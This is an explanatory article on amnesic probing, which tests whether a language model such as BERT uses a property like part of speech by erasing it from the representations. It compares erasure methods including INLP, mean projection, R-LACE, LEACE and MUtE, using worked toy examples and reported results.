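# Amnesic Probing: Testing Whether a Model Uses a Property by Erasing It

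## What a probe shows and what erasing the property adds

Amnesic probing tests whether a neural network uses information such as a word's part of speech when it produces its output. Researchers erase that information from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, run the rest of the network on the altered numbers, and compare the new output with the old. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) introduced the method and applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018. The established technique, probing, shows that information is present inside a model but not whether the model uses it.

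### Representations, layers and probes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word it might output. It first turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then updates these vectors in a series of steps called layers, each of which mixes in information from the other words in the text. A word's vector after a given layer is its representation at that layer. Most of the experiments use a version of BERT with 12 layers, in which each representation has 768 numbers.

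After the last layer, a final step turns a vector h into one score per vocabulary word, then turns the scores into probabilities. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) writes the scores as Wh + b, where W is a fixed table of weights with a row for each vocabulary word and b is a list of constants. At this point the text can influence the choice of word only through h, so h is a natural place to intervene.

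A person can't tell from a representation's 768 numbers whether a word is a noun, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the representation. They run labeled sentences through the model and fit the classifier to the resulting vectors without changing the model's weights. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example "The cat meows for dinner", for which a part-of-speech probe should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

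A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the entries. For grammatical number, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, write it as

$$p(\text{singular} \mid r) = \sigma(\theta \cdot r + b)$$

where r is the representation, θ holds one learned weight per entry, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a toy representation of two numbers, r = (2, −1), weights θ = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82: the probe gives an 82% chance of "singular". Many researchers prefer linear probes because, as Davies and Khakzar explain, a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise the labelling task by itself, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the model. The price is that a linear probe misses anything the model stores in a more tangled form.

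A probe's accuracy means little without the majority baseline, the score from always guessing the most common label. In the data of Elazar and colleagues, 86.09% of words share one named-entity label (these labels mark names of people, places and so on), so a probe that reaches 93.53% has gained only about 7 points. Their probe for dependency labels, which state a word's grammatical role relative to another word, reaches just 76.00%. But the most common dependency label covers only 11.44% of words, so this lower score is much stronger evidence that the property is readable.

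### Readable without being needed

A high probe score does not show that the model relies on the property, though it is natural to read it that way. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built an experiment in which a probe could score high on a property the model did not rely on.

Their main task was natural language inference: given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense therefore cannot help to separate implication from contradiction in this set. They also made a set with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and another with only singular objects (43,178). They trained sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector, on each controlled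 set, and trained comparison encoders on equally large random samples of the ordinary data. Finally, they probed all the encoders on separate sentences in which the property varied.

The results for one encoder, a recurrent network that averages its word vectors over the sentence, are typical:

| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training data (%) | Probe accuracy, property held constant in training (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
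|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.93 | 82.79 | 50 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 | 50 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 | 50 |

Making the property useless for the training task lowered the probe's score by less than one point. The encoders trained on past-tense pairs also did slightly better at inference on past-tense test pairs than the comparison encoders (65.08% against 63.53%), which supports the claim that they did not need tense.

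Part of the explanation is that the encoders began with pretrained word vectors, which already contained a good deal of grammatical information. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same encoder from random word vectors and trained it on the full data, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Even so, random-start encoders scored about the same whether or not tense had varied in training (63.75% and 63.07%), and both beat the baseline.

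An automatic parser did the sorting, and its tense labels agreed with those of the standard probing benchmark only 89.37% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. A further experiment avoided this problem by using artificial data. The "sentences" were strings of letters, and a premise implied a hypothesis if both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c into a randomly chosen half of the strings, after the first position, so it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Encoders with smaller vectors retained less of this useless information, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep it.

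These networks were small and older in design than BERT, but the same logic applies to BERT. A probe score cannot establish that a model uses a property. As Lasri and colleagues put it, readability is a necessary but not a sufficient condition for use.

### The test

Elazar and colleagues divide a model into an encoder h, which turns an input x into a representation h(x), and a classifier c, which turns that representation into a prediction c(h(x)). Each input also has a value, such as "noun", for some property Z. To test whether c uses Z, they erase Z from the representation, which gives h(x)^¬Z, and compare c(h(x)) with c(h(x)^¬Z).

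The experimenter chooses where to split the model into h and c. In the main experiments, h is all of BERT's layers and c is only the final word-prediction step, but Elazar and colleagues also erase properties after earlier layers, in which case c includes all the later layers. Erasure tests only whether c uses the property. If layer 5 uses a property and nothing after layer 12 does, erasing it after layer 12 will make it look unused.

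Amnesic probing does not retrain c. Elazar and colleagues rejected one common removal technique, which retrains the encoder against an adversary, because it would have replaced the original model they wanted to study. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They want to know whether a model already uses a property, and further training could teach it to use one it had ignored.

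The procedure has four steps.

1. Probe. Train a probe for Z on the representations. If it does no better than the majority baseline, the test ends there, since there is nothing readable to erase.
2. Erase. Change the representations so that such a probe fails. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats until new probes perform at about the baseline.
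3. Measure. Run c on the altered representations and record how its output has changed.
4. Control. Remove an equal number of randomly chosen directions, to see how much damage removal does by itself, and give the true labels of Z back to the model, to see whether its performance returns.

Step 2 is easy to do badly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting the single direction a probe uses does not remove the information the probe read. It recommends training a fresh probe on the altered representations before interpreting any change in behaviour. This takes little compute and helps avoid treating a property as erased when it is still present.

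### Measuring the change in behaviour

The simplest measure is word accuracy, the share of positions at which the model gives its highest probability to the word in the text. BERT's accuracy depends heavily on whether it can see that word. On the data of Elazar and colleagues, accuracy is 94.12% in the unmasked setting, where the word is part of the input and BERT only has to reproduce it. It is 56.98% in the masked setting, where a placeholder replaces the word and BERT must infer it from context.

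Most probing studies run BERT on unmasked text, but BERT learned by filling in masked words, so the masked setting is closer to its training. The setting also affects what a probe can find. Lasri and colleagues point out that the mask placeholder has the same starting vector whatever verb it hides, so that vector contains nothing about whether the verb is singular or plural. That information arrives from the other words as the layers proceed, and by the middle layers a linear probe can recover nearly all of it. A drop in performance after erasure therefore means that BERT has become worse at carrying over a word it was given if the word was unmasked, or worse at working out the word if it was masked.

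Word accuracy registers only changes in the top-ranked word. Elazar and colleagues add the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole probability distribution before erasure, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and erasure changes the probabilities of "is", "are" and "cat" from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1), or 0.236 − 0.139 + 0, about 0.097. The most probable word is still "is", so accuracy does not change even though the divergence is above 0. If erasure had produced (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) instead, "are" would have become the most probable word and the divergence would be about 0.63.

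In the unmasked experiments, erasing fine-grained part of speech gave an average divergence of 7.63. When the intact model is almost certain of one word, the divergence is close to minus the logarithm of the probability that the altered model gives to that word. In that case, assuming natural logarithms, 7.63 corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 2,000. The divergence rises when predictions change, whether they get worse or better.

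Both measures cover the whole vocabulary, and neither isolates the ability that the erased property should support. Lasri and colleagues instead use a task that a model can solve only with information about the property. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", the verb must agree with "boy", not with the nearer noun "keys". The model succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". Canby and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy on this task at 98.62% on sentences from Wikipedia, so there is plenty of room for accuracy to fall after erasure.

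Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, use a graded error, the probability of the wrong form divided by the combined probability of the wrong and right forms. If "is" is right and has probability 0.3, and "are" has 0.1, the error is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if these fell to 0.03 and 0.01, so the error can stay the same when the model becomes less confident in both forms, while the divergence would change.

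### Two inferences and how they fail

A drop in performance after erasure suggests that the model was using the property, and no change suggests that it was not. Elazar and colleagues drew both conclusions in the unmasked setting. A linear probe could predict fine-grained part of speech with 89.50% accuracy, and erasing that property cut word accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. A probe could also predict whether a word begins a phrase, with 85.12% accuracy against a baseline of 59.25%, but erasing that property left word accuracy at 94.21%, marginally above the original 94.00%. Across all six properties, they found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (p = 0.871). Six points are too few to settle a correlation, so the contrast between part of speech and phrase beginnings is better evidence that a probe can detect a property the model doesn't use.

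Concluding from a drop in performance that the model uses a property assumes that erasure removed that property and little else. Any large change to a representation can hurt a model. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) re-ran the part-of-speech experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that removing the same number of random directions hurt the model even more than INLP did. Erasure can also remove correlated information. Elazar and colleagues mention that a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so erasing the role may also remove some information about position.

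If erasing a property doesn't change a model's predictions, concluding that the model doesn't use the property assumes that the erasure was thorough and that the test targeted the right part of the model. INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may recover the property from what remains. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. If so, their null result at the last layer holds for that layer but not for BERT as a whole.

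*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that a probe could detect a signature of memorised passages in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Projecting out the probe's direction at layer 4 cut the strength of that signal from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages, losing at most 0.116 in log-probability per token, or about 11% of each token's probability. The paper concludes that the signature and the recall mechanism occupy separable directions. That may well be so, but the signature partly returned by layer 6 and the intervention removed only one direction, so the result does not rule out that recall uses the signature.

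A researcher can also change a property's value instead of erasing it. In the notation of Canby and colleagues, erasure is do(Z = 0), and a counterfactual intervention is do(Z = z′), for example turning the representation of a singular noun into that of a plural one. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with AlterRep, which takes the directions that INLP finds and flips the sign of the representation's components along them wherever they indicate the unwanted value, leaving the rest unchanged. This gives a more specific prediction than erasure. If BERT uses number to choose verbs, a flip from singular to plural should make it prefer "lock" to "locks", whereas after erasure we can predict only that its choices will get worse. Canby and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that an erased representation matches no sentence the model could receive, because "boy" has the counterpart "boys"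 but English has no version of the noun without number. However, a counterfactual intervention requires the experimenter to choose a replacement value, which erasure does not. That choice is simple for singular and plural but much harder for a property with 41 labels, such as dependency role.

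## How a property is erased from a representation

Erasing a property doesn't require choosing a replacement value, but the experimenter still has to decide which parts of the representation to change. The most common linear methods are INLP, mean projection, R-LACE and LEACE. All four remove directions from the representation, and they differ mainly in how those directions are chosen.

A toy case with two numbers per word is enough to compare them. Suppose half the words are singular and half are plural. The representations (x₁, x₂) of singular words average (1, 0), and those of plural words average (−1, 0). Within each class, both entries follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together: their covariance, the average product of their deviations from the class mean, is 0.8. As a matrix, the within-class covariance is

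$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

x₂ has the same distribution for singular and plural words, so it can't distinguish them on its own, but it helps a probe that also uses x₁. A singular word's x₁ is 1 plus some noise, and x₂ predicts much of that noise. Subtracting 0.8x₂ from x₁ reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.36. The best linear probe therefore has weights θ = (1, −0.8) and is right about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for a probe that uses only x₁.

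### INLP: train a probe, project, repeat

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP to remove gender from word vectors. For a property with two classes, INLP works as follows.

1. Train a linear probe on the representations and take its weights θ.
2. Form the projection onto the probe's nullspace, which is the set of vectors x for which θ·x = 0:

$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

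Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The matrix θθᵀ contains the products of all pairs of weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying x by P subtracts x's component along θ.

3. Apply P to every representation. The probe's weighted sum is now 0 for every word, so that probe has become useless.
4. Train a new probe on the projected representations, and return to step 2 unless the new probe does no better than the majority baseline. Elazar and colleagues stopped once the probe scored within one point of the baseline on held-out data.

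In the toy case, the first round removes the direction (1, −0.8). A word at (2, 1) has a weighted sum of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and moves to about (1.27, 1.59). The class means move from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to about (0.39, 0.49) and (−0.39, −0.49). The means still differ, and a new probe scores about 68%. This is well above the 50% baseline, so INLP runs a second round, which removes the one remaining dimension. Every word is now at (0, 0), and the probe scores 50%. INLP has also erased x₂, which had nothing to do with grammatical number.

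For a property with more than two classes, the probe has one row of weights per class, and the projection removes the directions of all the rows at once. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the weights of probes from different rounds are orthogonal, so the product of all the projections is itself a projection, onto the vectors orthogonal to all the probes' weights. Their code computes this projection directly from the weights, because multiplying many projection matrices accumulates rounding error.

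### Mean projection: remove the difference between class averages

The toy case suggests a simpler approach. The classes differ only in their means, so an eraser could remove the direction that connects the means and leave the rest alone. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed this method for two classes, with the projection direction

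$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means. Their objection to INLP concerns the probe that it usually trains, a support vector machine. This kind of classifier looks for the widest gap between two classes, so the points on the outer edge of each class determine its direction. Points in the interior, which may be most of the data, have no influence. Removing the resulting direction can spoil that particular classifier while leaving the bulk of the two classes well separated.

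In the toy case w = (2, 0), and mean projection maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). Both classes then have the same distribution, so no probe can score above 50%. The mean squared change, the average squared distance a word moves, is the average of x₁². This is 2.0, because the variance within each class adds 1 and the squared distance of each class mean from zero adds another 1.

Removing k − 1 directions is enough to erase a property with k classes. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues re-ran amnesic probing with a version that takes one vector per class, the mean of that class minus the mean of all the other words. Dependency labels give 41 vectors, but these span at most 40 dimensions. This is because each vector is a multiple of the difference between its class mean and the overall mean, and those differences, weighted by how common each class is, add up to zero.

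Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared mean projection with INLP on GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives each word one vector regardless of context. A single mean projection hid gender from a linear probe as well as INLP did in 10 to 15 rounds. Similarities between word vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after INLP (a correlation of 0.489) than after mean projection (0.373). But adding random projections after mean projection gave the same improvement, which suggests that INLP's later rounds behave much like random removals.

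Mean projection can work poorly when a few extreme points pull a class mean away from most of the class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose using a higher-dimensional version of the median instead, and they prove that it comes close to the best possible single projection in the worst case. This median takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

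### R-LACE: a contest at a fixed rank

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the best projection directly. The experimenter fixes the number of directions to remove, k in their notation (not the number of classes). A projection P then competes with a probe θ:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k} \sum_{n} \ell\left(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\right)$$

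In this formula xₙ is the representation of word n, yₙ is its true label, g⁻¹ turns the weighted sum into a prediction, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for bad predictions. 𝒫ₖ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove k directions. Training adjusts the probe to make the total loss small and the projection to make it large. INLP also trains a probe to minimise the loss, but it then removes the direction that probe used, even if removing a different direction would raise the next probe's loss more.

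Optimising over projections is awkward because a weighted average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") allows these averages during the search. It alternates gradient steps for the probe and for P, and after each step on P it moves P back into the allowed set. The experimenter should choose the smallest k that reduces the probe to chance accuracy.

In the toy case with k = 1, the solution is the same as mean projection. Removing any one direction leaves only a line, and the class means coincide on that line only if the removed direction is (1, 0).

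R-LACE's advantage over INLP is clearer on real representations. Ravfogel and colleagues took BERT's vectors for short biographies, reduced them to 300 dimensions, and tried to remove the gender of the person described. A linear probe could predict gender with 99.32% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 53.52%. Removing one direction with R-LACE cut this to 52.48%, while removing the first direction found by INLP left it at 98.98%. INLP needed about 100 rounds to reach the baseline, and by then the accuracy of a classifier predicting profession from the same vectors had dropped from 79.14% to 71.94%. After R-LACE, it was 78.86%.

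### LEACE: the smallest linear edit

INLP and R-LACE both stop when a probe fails, so confidence in the result depends on how well the probe was trained. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that, for convex losses such as the cross-entropy used to train most probes, no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same mean representation. This condition can be checked without a probe, and the paper calls a representation that meets it linearly guarded.

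If all the class means coincide, a linear probe can't do better than a constant prediction for every word. For a convex loss, the probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average prediction, which is its prediction at the class mean. Equal class means therefore give equal average predictions, and a constant set to that prediction does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if two class means differ, starting from a constant prediction and tilting the probe's weights slightly towards the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the constant wasn't optimal.

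An equivalent condition is that no entry of the representation has any covariance with the class labels. This gives a test for any eraser that multiplies representations by a matrix and adds a constant vector: the matrix must send the differences between class means to zero. Mean projection passes. The test also leaves some freedom, because it fixes what the eraser must remove but not where the points must land. Belrose and colleagues used this freedom to find the eraser with the smallest mean squared change:

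$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P W (x - E[x])$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is a representation and E[x] is the average representation over all words, whatever their class.
- W is a whitening matrix. It rescales and mixes the entries so that they become uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Formally W = (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of all the representations together.
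- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ holds the covariance of each entry of the representation with each class label. These columns are the directions that separate the class means after whitening.

In LEACE, P gives the part of the vector to subtract, whereas in INLP it gives the part to keep.

In the toy case E[x] is (0, 0). The covariance of all the words together is larger than the covariance within a class, because the gap between the means adds 1 to the variance of x₁:

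$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Whitening moves the word at (2, 1) to about (1.31, 0.58). The whitened class means lie along the direction (0.80, −0.30), and the word's component along that direction is about (0.97, −0.36). Undoing the whitening turns this component into (1.2, 0), and subtracting that from (2, 1) gives (0.8, 1). In this example, LEACE maps any word at (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂), and the mean squared change is 1.36.

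LEACE and mean projection both slide points along the line that connects the class means, but they stop at different places. Mean projection sets x₁ to 0. LEACE sets it to 0.8x₂, the best linear guess of x₁ from the entry it keeps. The two results contain the same information, since x₂ determines both, but the difference matters because amnesic probing does not retrain the rest of the model. The later layers learned to work with vectors in which x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, and LEACE preserves some of that pattern.

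| Eraser | Where (2, 1) ends up | Directions removed | Mean squared change | Best linear probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.27, 1.59) | 1 | 0.83 | about 68% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 50% |
| R-LACE, one direction | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 50% |
| LEACE | (0.8, 1) | 1 | 1.36 | 50% |

An orthogonal projection moves a point to the nearest place on the line it keeps, so it is the gentlest option once that line is fixed. Earlier work assumed it was the gentlest option overall, but LEACE can change the representation less because it also chooses the line. If the entries are already uncorrelated with equal variance, whitening only scales them all by the same factor, and LEACE reduces to mean projection. *MidSteer* (2026) uses the same fact to connect erasure to steering, which changes a model's output by editing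 its representations. It proves that steering away a concept is equivalent to LEACE when the representations have zero mean and uncorrelated entries of unit variance.

Belrose and colleagues report that LEACE ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE on the biography data, since it needs only means and covariances and no training. They also prove that it makes the smallest possible edit under many measures of size. But this guarantee covers only the overall size of the edit, and an experimenter may care more about some information than the rest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that achieves the same linear guarding while preserving the covariance between the representations and the labels of some task.

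Small edits also make it possible to erase a property at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. The procedure fits an eraser for the first layer, applies it, passes the altered vectors to the next layer, and fits the next eraser on those. A researcher can't fit all the erasers on the intact model because erasing at layer 1 changes the input to layer 2, so an eraser fitted to layer 2's original vectors would use outdated averages. According to Belrose and colleagues, concept scrubbing with INLP would reduce a model's output to gibberish because INLP deletes so much at each layer.

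### Why INLP removes so many directions

The condition on class means also sets the number of directions that an eraser needs. With k classes there are k differences between a class mean and the overall mean, and since their weighted sum is zero, at most k − 1 of them are independent. Removing those is enough. The original amnesic probing experiments removed far more (the counts are for unmasked BERT):

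| Property | Classes | Directions sufficient for linear erasure | Directions INLP removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 40 | 738 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 45 | 44 | 585 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 11 | 264 |
| Named-entity label | 19 | 18 | 133 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 1 | 22 |

In the masked setting, the count of removed directions for dependency labels reached 820, more than the vector's 768 entries, and Elazar and colleagues note that the procedure had removed all the information. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern with 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of BERT's representations by 360, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a probe still scored above the majority baseline after INLP.

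The toy case shows where the excess comes from. A good probe picks up the difference between the class means and also uses other entries to cancel noise. Cancelling noise tilts its weights away from the line between the means, from (1, 0) to (1, −0.8), so removing the probe's direction removes only part of the difference. The gap between the means falls from 2 to about 1.25 in the first round, and the next probe finds what is left. With hundreds of correlated entries there are many more ways to cancel noise, so the tilt can be much larger and each round can remove a much smaller share of the gap. This is a plausible explanation for the BERT result above, where removing INLP's first direction lowered the gender probe's accuracy by only a third of a point.

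Ravfogel and colleagues proved a version of this in the R-LACE paper for linear regression, where the probe predicts a number instead of a class. The best regression weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the representations and y the values to predict. An eraser should remove the direction Xᵀy, the covariance between X and y. These directions generally differ, so INLP starts by removing the wrong one.

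In 2020, INLP's developers concluded from its many rounds that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace" of word vectors. Later results contradict this, since removing one direction is enough to hide gender from linear probes, both in GloVe and in BERT's biography vectors. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) argues more generally that the number of rounds an iterative eraser takes can change when the same representations are written in different coordinates, while the smallest number of directions that must be removed stays the same.

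In the toy case, replacing x₁ with (x₁ − 0.8x₂)/0.6 and keeping x₂ is a reversible change, so no information is gained or lost. In the new coordinates, the two entries are uncorrelated within each class, the best probe points along the line between the means, and INLP finishes after one round instead of two. The number of rounds therefore depends partly on how the information is laid out in the representation, so it is a poor measure of how much of the representation a property occupies.

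### What linear erasure leaves behind

The 50% accuracy in the toy case depends partly on the bell curves. Equal class means guarantee that no linear probe beats a constant on a convex loss, but accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose an erased representation is a single number, which for singular words is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%, and for plural words is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. Both classes average 0, so LEACE and mean projection would leave these numbers unchanged, and a probe trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing. But guessing "singular" for positive numbers and "plural" for negative ones would be right 90% of the time.

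Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe theoretical cases in which outliers make mean projection perform poorly, while Belrose and colleagues prove that it always achieves linear guarding. These results are compatible because the first concerns the number of mistakes the best possible linear classifier makes, and the second concerns loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly cautions that equal class means don't force AUROC to 50%. AUROC is the probability that a probe's score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other.

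The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the means. New words have slightly different averages, so a little information can survive. In the re-run by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, a new probe for fine-grained part of speech scored 16.28% after LEACE and 16.66% after mean projection, compared with about 90% on the intact representations and a majority baseline of 13.22%. These small leftovers seem unlikely to matter much. A more serious limitation is that linear guarding holds on average over a whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a probe might fail to recover gender from all the biographies in a dataset but still recover it among the nurses alone.

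The largest leftovers are nonlinear patterns, which a probe such as a small neural network can still use. Suppose that after mean projection, x₂ averages 0 in both classes but has a standard deviation of 1 for singular words and 3 for plural words. A linear probe can't use this difference, but a rule that guesses "plural" whenever x₂ is far from 0 would be right about 74% of the time.

Real representations contain many such patterns. In the original INLP experiment on GloVe vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear probe's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. After a single mean projection, a nonlinear classifier reached 81.6%, and after R-LACE, two nonlinear classifiers each exceeded 90%.

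Whether this matters for amnesic probing depends on where the eraser is applied. After BERT's last layer, the word scores are weighted sums, so linear erasure guarantees that each score has the same average for every class. Picking the highest score is nonlinear, so the guarantee isn't complete, but that step leaves little room to rebuild the property. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is nonlinear and could recover much more. The R-LACE paper therefore advises feeding the output of a linear eraser only to linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues are less concerned, citing evidence that neural networks mostly encode features in linear directions. If so, a linear eraser may remove most of what the later layers would use.

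### Nonlinear erasers

The obvious remedy, erasing against a stronger probe, has proved difficult. Retraining the model against an adversary that tries to read the property, a technique Elazar and colleagues rejected, can also fail unnoticed. The R-LACE paper includes a BERT model trained this way to hide gender. The adversary's accuracy was close to chance by the end of training, but a newly trained probe recovered gender with 99.57% accuracy.

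Kernel methods map each representation to a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of its entries, and then erase linearly among those features, without changing the model. In the example with unequal spreads, the square of x₂ averages 1 for singular words and 9 for plural words, so a linear eraser given the squares would detect the difference. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies the R-LACE contest in such a feature space. However, the protection often fails for features other than the chosen ones, and Belrose and colleagues cite findings that an eraser fitted with one kernel does not generalise well to a different one.

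*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that linear erasure inside a feature space stops only linear probes in that space. A probe that combines the features nonlinearly can still succeed, unless the mapped representations are roughly Gaussian. Obliviator instead minimises a measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which reaches zero only when the representation and the property are fully independent (for suitable kernels). This optimisation problem has no closed-form solution. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output may also have a different number of dimensions from the original representation. This would be awkward in amnesic probing, since the rest of the model accepts only vectors of the original length.

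Another line of work repeats INLP's loop with a neural network as the probe. The method of Iskander and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, trains the network, then moves each representation towards the surface on which the network is undecided between the classes. If p is the network's probability for one class, the method minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log p - \log(1-p)\right)^2$$

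which is zero when p is one half. For a linear probe without a constant term, one step of the right size reproduces INLP's projection exactly. For a neural network, each representation moves in its own direction, so the procedure doesn't flatten the whole space by one dimension in every round.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also erase a property with a projection. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection of a chosen rank that makes the full distributions of the classes, not just their averages, match as closely as possible. Its measure of mismatch doesn't explicitly force the means to be equal, so they first apply a version of LEACE to guarantee at least linear erasure. A lower rank erases the property more thoroughly but also removes more of the other information in the representation.

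*MANCE* can be combined with any of these erasers to keep each edit within the region that natural representations occupy. This partly answers Canby and colleagues' objection that an erased vector doesn't correspond to any sentence the model could receive.

All of these methods need a test for success, and nonlinear erasers have no shortcut like comparing class means. Researchers instead train probes to recover the property and report that the probes fail. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that much of the earlier work used a weak probe, the scikit-learn library's standard network of 100 hidden units, which makes erasure look better than it is. Its own evaluation trains each probe three times from different starting points and reports the most successful attempt. This is a sensible minimum, although a failed probe can never rule out that a better one would succeed.

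### Limits on perfect erasure, and MUtE

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect a representation against every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data arose. They argue that erasing a property is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that in the worst case a representation could hold the property in encrypted form. An erasure method would then have to break the encryption to find what to remove. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ordinary training probably doesn't encrypt the part of speech, but the conjecture does explain why nonlinear methods lack a guarantee like LEACE's.

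*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) studies how much information an eraser with unlimited computation could keep while removing every trace of a property. Suppose singular words occupy three points with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and plural words occupy three other points with the same probabilities. An eraser can merge each singular point with the plural point of equal probability. No one could then tell a word's number from its merged point, but anyone who already knew the number could recover the original point. If the plural probabilities were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the points could not be paired this way, and an eraser that sends each point to one fixed place would have to discard more information. The method assumes that representations take finitely many values with known probabilities, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that these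 probabilities may be hard to estimate from little data.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the idea to continuous representations. The best eraser uses a separate reversible map for each class, and every map sends its class to the same distribution. This erases the property completely because the classes can no longer be told apart, and it loses nothing else because each map can be reversed.

In the toy case, the map for singular words subtracts the singular mean, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁ − 1, x₂). The map for plural words subtracts the plural mean, which gives (x₁ + 1, x₂). Both classes now have the same bell-shaped distribution, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can do better than 50%, and the representation keeps both dimensions. Every word moves a distance of exactly 1, so the mean squared change is 1.0. LEACE's is higher, at 1.36, because it must apply a single formula to all words.

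The construction also produces counterfactuals. Applying the singular map to a singular word and then the inverse of the plural map moves the word to where its plural counterpart should be. In the toy case, a singular word at (2, 1) goes to (1, 1) when erased and to (0, 1) when made plural. A word and its counterfactual always share the same erased representation. The same maps can therefore both erase a property and change its value, the two interventions that Canby and colleagues contrast. *MidSteer* finds a similar but simpler link for linear edits, where an eraser sets the covariance between representation and property to zero and a concept switch reverses its sign.

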